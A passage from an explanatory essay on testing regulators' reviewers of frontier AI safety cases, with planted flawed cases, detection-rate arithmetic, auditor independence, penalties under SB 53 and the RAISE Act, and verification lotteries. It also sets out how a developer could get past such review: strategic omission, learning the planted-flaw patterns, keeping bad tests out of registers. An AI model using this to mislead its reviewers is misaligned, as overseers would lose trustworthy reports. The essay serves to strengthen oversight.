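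Keeping reviewers blind is harder for AI than for firearms. Houston aimed for hidden cases to make up about 5% of the firearms section's usual output, or one a month. A regulator of frontier AI might receive only a few safety cases a year from companies its staff know well, so an invented developer would stand out. The regulator could instead tell reviewers that a batch contains both flawed and sound cases without saying how many of each. Or, with the developers' permission, it could alter copies of real cases before its reviewers have seen the originals. Someone outside the review team should hold the answers and make sure a test case never leads to a real approval.

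An announced batch will probably make reviewers look better than they are, because they know somebody is checking, but it is much faster. At Houston's rate of one hidden case a month, 60 flawed cases would take five years.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a regulator tests its reviewers on 60 flawed cases, 15 from each class, and 40 sound ones. The reviewers catch 45 of the flawed cases and wrongly reject 6 of the sound ones, so they miss 25% of the flawed cases and reject 15% of the sound ones.

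The regulator mainly wants to know how far it can trust an approval. Let r be the share of real cases that mislead, m the share of misleading cases that reviewers miss, and f the share of sound cases that they wrongly reject. The share of approved cases that mislead is then

rm / (rm + (1 − r)(1 − f)).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 real cases, or 20%, are misleading. The reviewers pass 50 of these and 680 of the 800 sound cases. About 7% of the approved cases (50 of 730) are then misleading, much lower than the original 20%.

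This calculation assumes that real developers use the four kinds of gaming equally often. Suppose instead that they use only one kind. The results for each kind might look like this.

| Class | Caught, out of 15 | Approved cases that mislead, if all gaming is of this class |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 5 | 16% |
| Weak evidence | 14 | 2% |
| Misleading argument | 14 | 2% |
| Coordinated falsehood | 12 | 6% |

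If developers game cases only by omission, the review reduces the share of misleading cases from 20% to just 16%. The pattern in the table is invented but plausible. The language models that Fox and colleagues used to check medical notes were also much worse at finding missing facts than added ones.

Developers choose how to mislead, and one that knows or guesses that reviewers rarely notice omissions has every reason to leave things out rather than make a weak trial look strong. Reviewers' detection rate for the class of flaw they miss most often is therefore a better guide to the danger from a capable developer than their average rate.

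Fifteen cases per class is a small sample. With 5 of 15 caught, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 15% to 58%, so the share of approved cases that mislead could be anywhere from 11% to 20%. At 20%, the review is useless against omissions, because reviewers reject cases with omissions no more often than sound ones. Even if reviewers had caught all 15, the method used to calculate an upper limit for attacks on Model M's filter would give an upper limit of 18% for the true miss rate.

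The test cannot measure how many real cases are misleading, and the share of approved cases that mislead depends heavily on that number. With the reviewers' original scores, if half of all real cases were misleading, about 23% of the approved ones would still be misleading.

The regulator should look at the rejections as well. If 20% of real cases are misleading, the reviewers would reject 150 misleading cases and 120 sound ones out of every 1,000. About 44% of the rejected cases would therefore be sound. This is tolerable if a rejection leads to more questions, but very unfair if it leads straight to a fine.

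### When the planted flaws are too easy

All these figures depend on the assumption that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption for airports by asking 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the doctored X-ray images. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse.

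Unrealistic images should generally be easier to catch, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overestimates how often screeners would detect a real threat. As a rough calculation, if screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. Real threats could be even harder to catch, because people who smuggle bombs try to hide them.

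The 7% in the worked example is therefore probably too low. A test with easy flaws can still be useful for comparisons. Screeners who do better on projected images also do better on a certification exam, which suggests the scores rank people roughly correctly. A regulator could likewise use synthetic cases to test whether its reviewers catch more omissions after it introduces a test register, even if the measured detection rates before and after are both too high.

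The test author can make the flaws more realistic by copying real ones. The Cruise crash report, which ended at a natural stopping point, the first impact, is a good model for an omission, and TEPCO's redated welding records are one for a coordinated falsehood. The author can also show the files to people who won't take the test and ask them to guess which ones were altered. If they can tell from a change in writing style or a gap in the page numbers, the reviewers can too.

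Repeated text can also reveal that a case is a test. The record format Brandes used came with five older examples from different fields. All five came from a template and had identical text in the section on how to challenge a decision. A reviewer who read several safety cases like that would soon recognise the invented ones.

The proportion of flawed cases also affects the results. People are worse at finding things that are rare, so reviewers who discover that 60 cases in a batch of 100 are flawed will probably look harder than they would at work. They may also become too suspicious of the sound ones. The regulator could bring the proportion closer to its guess about real cases, but to include 60 flawed cases at a rate of 20%, it would need 240 sound ones instead of 40, and a safety case takes a long time to write and review.

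### When people learn the test

Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could learn to look for signs of a doctored image rather than for weapons. Safety-case reviewers could make the same mistake. After several rounds of testing, they might always check the price list for an untested version of the model, because that was the flaw planted last year, and pay less attention to everything else.

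Developers who get hold of the flawed cases can learn what reviewers look for. For example, if every planted omission leaves a trace in the test register, a developer that knows this will keep the tests with the worst results out of the register. The regulator therefore needs to retire cases after using them and keep inventing new kinds of flaw. If it uses a language model to help with reviews, it should also keep the cases out of anything the model's developer could use as training data.

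In *Beyond Object Validation*, Liu (2026) plans a test with some of these protections. The test concerns software that produces a package of documents. In one release, the report announced a score of 100, but the underlying ledger supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate. Each document passed its own automatic checks because no check compared the report's score with the ledger's. Liu attributes this partly to the program that wrote the documents and the one that checked them sharing code and assumptions, so the same error could appear in both.

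Liu's planned test would collect 40 to 60 separate faults and keep at least 20% of them hidden from the people developing the checks. A fault that causes several visible problems would count only once. The test would also measure how often the checks block a good release, and would include a system that another organisation maintains. Liu had not yet run the test when the paper came out in July 2026.

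The problem of shared assumptions also applies to people. The person who wrote the review procedure will tend to plant flaws that it is designed to catch, so someone else should write the flawed cases. Ideally, this would be a person who has prepared safety cases for a developer and knows where they would hide something.

The public has a right to know how reliable the review is, but publishing a table like the one above would show developers that omitting information is the best way to game the review. The regulator could publish the lowest detection rate without saying which type of flaw it applies to, and release the full table once it has dealt with the weakness.

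### When the test itself is wrong

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of a faulty test. NovaFabric is software that records what AI agents do, in a form that auditors can check for tampering. It also removes passwords and access keys from the records before anyone shares them. An early draft of the paper reported that the software had removed every secret planted in the test.

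The two scenarios behind that figure contained no planted secrets. A third contained a made-up key, which the software did not remove in any of the ten runs. That failure was not informative either, because the software recognises 14 formats that real companies use for their keys, and the made-up key did not match any of them.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew the figure and built a new test with one fake key in each of the 14 formats and nine decoys, harmless strings that the software should have left alone. In every run, the software removed all 14 keys but also destroyed three of the decoys, including identifiers for a program version and for the agent's run. Without the decoys, the software would have had a perfect score while deleting evidence that an auditor might need. After repairs, it removed all 14 keys and kept all nine decoys.

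Since the repairs, the software leaves in one company's older keys because they have exactly the same form as the run identifiers. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports this case separately rather than dropping it from the results. Each fake key in the new test matches a format that the software already recognises, so the perfect score doesn't show how many real secrets in other formats would get through.

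A regulator can avoid the original mistake by having someone who knows the answers check, before the test, that each case contains its intended flaw and that reviewers could find it from the available records. The regulator also needs to keep a reliable record of the answers. Neuman and colleagues had to exclude 12 bullet comparisons because staff had not marked the items or the ink had rubbed off, so nobody could tell which gun had fired them.

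The sound cases need just as much care, because their author may have missed a mistake. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case raised doubts that DeepMind had not, and whoever writes an invented case will probably overlook some too. When reviewers reject a sound case, someone other than its author should read their reasons before counting the rejection as an error. If two of the six rejected cases in the worked example turned out to have real flaws, the reviewers would have wrongly rejected 4 of 38 sound cases, or 11% rather than 15%. Someone should also recheck the 34 sound cases that the reviewers approved, since these might contain flaws that both the author and the reviewers missed.

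## Reviewer independence, access and penalties

Reviewers who catch nearly every flaw a regulator plants to test them may still write misleading reports if reporting a real flaw would cost them money. If an outside firm reviews Model M, the developer may pay its fee, control its access to the model and the staff, and decide whether to hire it again. A nonprofit that refuses payment still needs the developer's permission to examine the next model. A developer can discourage harsh reports without offering a bribe, because if it drops a harsh reviewer even once, other reviewers will notice.

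### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they hire and pay. The safeguards looked strict. For example, the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Audits often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, so some auditors presumably did not take them all.

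Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
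- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% of them over it. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. A reading in that band passes without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

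The new system made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. This is the most useful finding for anyone who commissions reviews of AI, because it suggests that the new system changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

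The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because an accurate report was likely to bring them a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded it tenfold. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extreme plants, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

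Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If the regulator only raised the fee, auditors could pocket the difference, and if it only repeated the readings, plants would still look for lenient auditors. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit. Auditors reported noticeably higher readings once the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised that comparison.

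### How far the result carries over to AI

Repeat checks are easy for pollution, because an engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers. Rerunning a fifth of Model M's tests would work in much the same way and would probably catch a contractor who invented scores, but it would do less to catch a reviewer who accepted a bad argument. Nobody can measure whether four claims are enough to support a top-level claim, so a second reviewer can only offer another opinion.

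The market for AI reviewers is also much smaller than Gujarat's market for auditors. Gujarat's experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas OpenAI's November agreements cover four assessors. Random assignment gives less protection when it draws from four organisations that all want to work with the same few developers. A reviewer may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's affairs first, though a long assignment gives the two sides time to become friendly.

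The central pool would be easier to copy. From 2027, New York will charge large AI developers a share of the cost of administering its frontier AI law, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A regulator could collect reviewers' fees the same way and choose the reviewers itself. Until then, anyone relying on a review can ask what it cost and how many hours it took. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months, so a firm that billed for one week of work is unlikely to have examined a similar case as closely.

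### When gaming stops paying

Accurate reviews change a developer's behaviour only if being caught is expensive. Let G be what the developer gains by gaming the case, F the fine, and p the chance of having to pay it. If the developer cares only about money, gaming stops paying when

p × F > G.

Suppose Model M's developer would gain $200 million from an approval it doesn't deserve, perhaps by launching before a rival.

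| Fine | Chance of paying it above which gaming stops paying |
|---|---|
| $1 million | None, since even a certain fine costs less than the gain |
| $30 million | None |
| $400 million | 50% |
| $1.2 billion, or 3% of a $40 billion turnover | About 17% |

A developer is less likely to pay a fine than a reviewer is to notice something wrong. In the invented trial of 100 safety cases, reviewers caught 5 of the 15 with omissions. If a regulator could prove half of those in court, a developer whose case had omissions would have a one in six chance of paying. At those odds, even the $1.2 billion fine would only cancel out the gain.

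The formula assumes that the developer keeps the $200 million after being caught. If the regulator withdraws the approval in time to remove the whole gain, the condition becomes p × F > (1 − p) × G. The threshold then falls to about 14% for the largest fine but is still 99.5% for a $1 million fine. With the smaller fine, a developer that is caught ends up only $1 million worse off than when it started, so it has almost no reason not to try.

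Suspending a model can cost a developer more than a fine. Suppose Model M would bring in 5% of the developer's turnover, or about $5.5 million a day. A five-hour suspension would cost more in revenue than a $1 million fine, and a 37-day suspension would cost more than $200 million, though some customers would buy later. Cruise paid $2 million over its misleading crash reports, but California had already suspended its driverless permits.

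Concern for reputation can encourage a developer to be honest, since customers who catch it lying may leave. But Gujarat's auditors had reason to build a reputation for leniency, because the plants they audited were their customers.

The person who makes the decision may also have different incentives from the company. If the head of product gets a $500,000 bonus for releasing Model M and the company pays any fine, a larger corporate fine may not change the decision. If the chance of being caught is one in six, a personal loss would have to exceed $3 million to outweigh the bonus. The prospect of prison, or of never working in the industry again, might deter someone even if the chance of being caught were much lower.

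### What the law punishes

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, bans "materially false or misleading" statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek this penalty, and only from these larger developers. At that maximum, the developer of Model M would have to be fined for 200 separate violations before the fines matched its gain.

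The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but the attorney general may have to argue about what people at the company knew. Override records and dated test registers would be valuable evidence of this.

A lie about Model M might not fall under the ban. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Model M's top-level claim is about novices who use the model to carry out attacks themselves, and that risk could fall outside the definition.

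SB 53 also doesn't require a safety case or an outside review. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, if at all. The rules on redactions are better because they allow some inspection of what a developer leaves out. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

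New York's RAISE Act has the same ban and good-faith exception, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the Senate's *Violations* (2026), so it would take 68 violations to exceed $200 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

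Both states lowered their original penalties. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximums had been $10 million and $30 million. Even the original maximums would not have outweighed a $200 million gain from a single violation, so the cuts matter less than they seem to, at least for a large developer.

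Illinois has taken up independent audits in SB 315. The Gujarat results suggest that the value of such audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a formal request. Because "incomplete" information counts, the Commission can more easily punish strategic omission, provided its request covered the omitted information. But these are maximums, and a developer will decide whether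 to mislead the Commission based on the fine it expects.

### Protecting the people who know

Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection in cases that outside records don't cover, such as private rehearsals of a test. Suppose ten people know that Model M's developer hid a trial, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 18%, slightly above the threshold for the $1.2 billion fine. This optimistically assumes that every report leads to the full fine, but it shows why a developer would want few people to know and why the law should make reporting less dangerous.

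SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

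The engineer who tested Model M's filter would probably qualify. An outside contractor who attacked the filter might not, because the act refers to employees. This could be an important gap, since the person who exposed TEPCO worked for General Electric, not TEPCO. The special protection also doesn't cover people who go to a journalist. An employee outside the safety teams has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

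### Promises that no court can enforce

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so F in the formula above is zero for a company that breaks the accord, and any deterrent has to come from reputation or political pressure.

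Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to allowing this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see much that a visiting reviewer would miss, such as abandoned tests and arguments between staff. They could also become more dependent on the developer, because it grants their access and can withdraw it. OpenAI chose the four assessors it signed with in November.

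Anyone relying on an embedded evaluator's report should ask who pays the evaluator, whether the developer can end the arrangement early, and whether the developer would have to explain publicly why it did so. The report should also list every request for access that the developer refused. A fixed-term contract that only a regulator could end would address most evaluators' main worry, which is that the developer will drop them after one critical report.

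SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable, because it penalises large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks. A commitment to embedded evaluators therefore has more force in a framework than in an essay. The developer could still remove the commitment later, but would have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. However, a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less in its framework.

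### Seven mechanisms against gaming

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for AI safety research, with seven mechanisms to stop people from only appearing to comply. The code is meant for research claims, but its strictest tier covers claims that companies use to justify deployment, and the mechanisms would suit safety cases.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it would make harder for Model M's developer |
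|---|---|---|
| Random spot-checks | Someone compares a random sample of accepted work with its supporting files | Citing a trial that has no data behind it |
| Verification by lottery | Outsiders repeat or attack a fixed share of important claims, drawn at random | Steering checkers towards its best tests |
| Signed releases | Authors publish a hash for each important file | Replacing a test report after approval |
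| Public corrections | Anyone can report an error, and the replies stay visible | Ignoring a known mistake |
| Logged exceptions | A public log lists what is withheld, why, and when to reconsider | Withholding the filter report indefinitely |
| Minimum fields for attack tests | Reports state the threat, the limits on the attackers and what counts as success | Describing weak attacks as a thorough test |
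| Disclosure of special access | Authors state what access or computing power outsiders lack | Presenting a result as easy to reproduce when it isn't |

The lottery does the most to change the developer's incentives. Suppose Model M's file relies on 20 test results and outsiders repeat four of them, the same 20% rate as in Gujarat. If the developer falsified one result, the lottery has a 20% chance of selecting it. If the developer falsified three, the chance of selecting at least one is 51%. Someone other than the developer should make the draw, and only after the developer has submitted the file. Otherwise, the developer could correct those four results beforehand.

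If a repeat test exposes a false result only half the time, a 20% chance of selection gives a 10% chance of detection, which is too low for even a $1.2 billion fine to deter the developer. For that fine to deter, the lottery would have to cover at least a third of the results. A regulator should also check the most important results every time and use the lottery for the rest, since one false result could decide the whole case.

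Navaie argues that if a lottery decides which claims are checked, a laboratory can't avoid checks by presenting its strongest claims as less important. But the lottery covers only claims in the top two of the code's four tiers, so a laboratory could remove a claim from the draw by placing it in a lower tier. An outsider should therefore assign the tiers as well.

These mechanisms have had little testing. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. One person judged all ten papers, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, though even then independent checks would be uncommon. The pilot is evidence that the field needs something like the lottery, but not that the lottery would work. Navaie describes the code as a proposal and accepts that a well-funded organisation could still produce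 convincing but hollow paperwork.

### Cost, secrecy, scarce reviewers and candour

Independent review takes money and time. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs of their reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but reviewing a frontier safety case requires far more expensive people than inspecting a chimney. A company with a $40 billion turnover can easily afford them, but it will worry more about delay, especially if its rivals don't face the same review. For this reason, Navaie expects few laboratories to adopt strict checks on their own, and suggests that journals, funders or regulators require them from everyone. One suggestion is that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.

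Every outsider who reads how to defeat Model M's filter could leak the method, so someone has to decide who sees what. Navaie would have a committee with outside members decide on each restriction, sign the decision publicly and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. A company could still fill the committee with friends, so anyone who challenges a restriction would get a second review by a panel with at least half new members.

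The shortage of qualified reviewers is harder to solve. Many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them, or would like to. If a regulator excluded everyone with such a connection, it might be left with reviewers who can't follow the argument. It could instead ban reviewers from working for the developer for a period after the review, and pay them enough to make the ban tolerable. Gujarat used a simpler separation. The colleges that did the repeat checks were licensed for a different class of plant, so they were not competing for the auditors' clients.

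Heavy penalties can also make developers less candid. If every statement in a safety case could lead to a fine, lawyers will remove the tentative and self-critical passages, which are often the most useful to a reviewer. A developer that discovers a mistake after approval may keep quiet. Suppose the fine for concealment is $1.2 billion and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected cost of silence is then $120 million, so a developer that thinks only about money will disclose the mistake only if disclosure would cost less, including any lost sales.

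A regulator can encourage developers to report their own errors by imposing little or no fine for those they report before anyone else finds them. But the developer should not keep an approval it obtained with the error, or its best strategy would be to submit a misleading case, launch the model and confess later. The regulator should reassess the case and, if the error mattered, suspend the approval while it does so. A developer whose model depends on the approval therefore still has a reason to hide errors, and no level of fine removes this conflict entirely.
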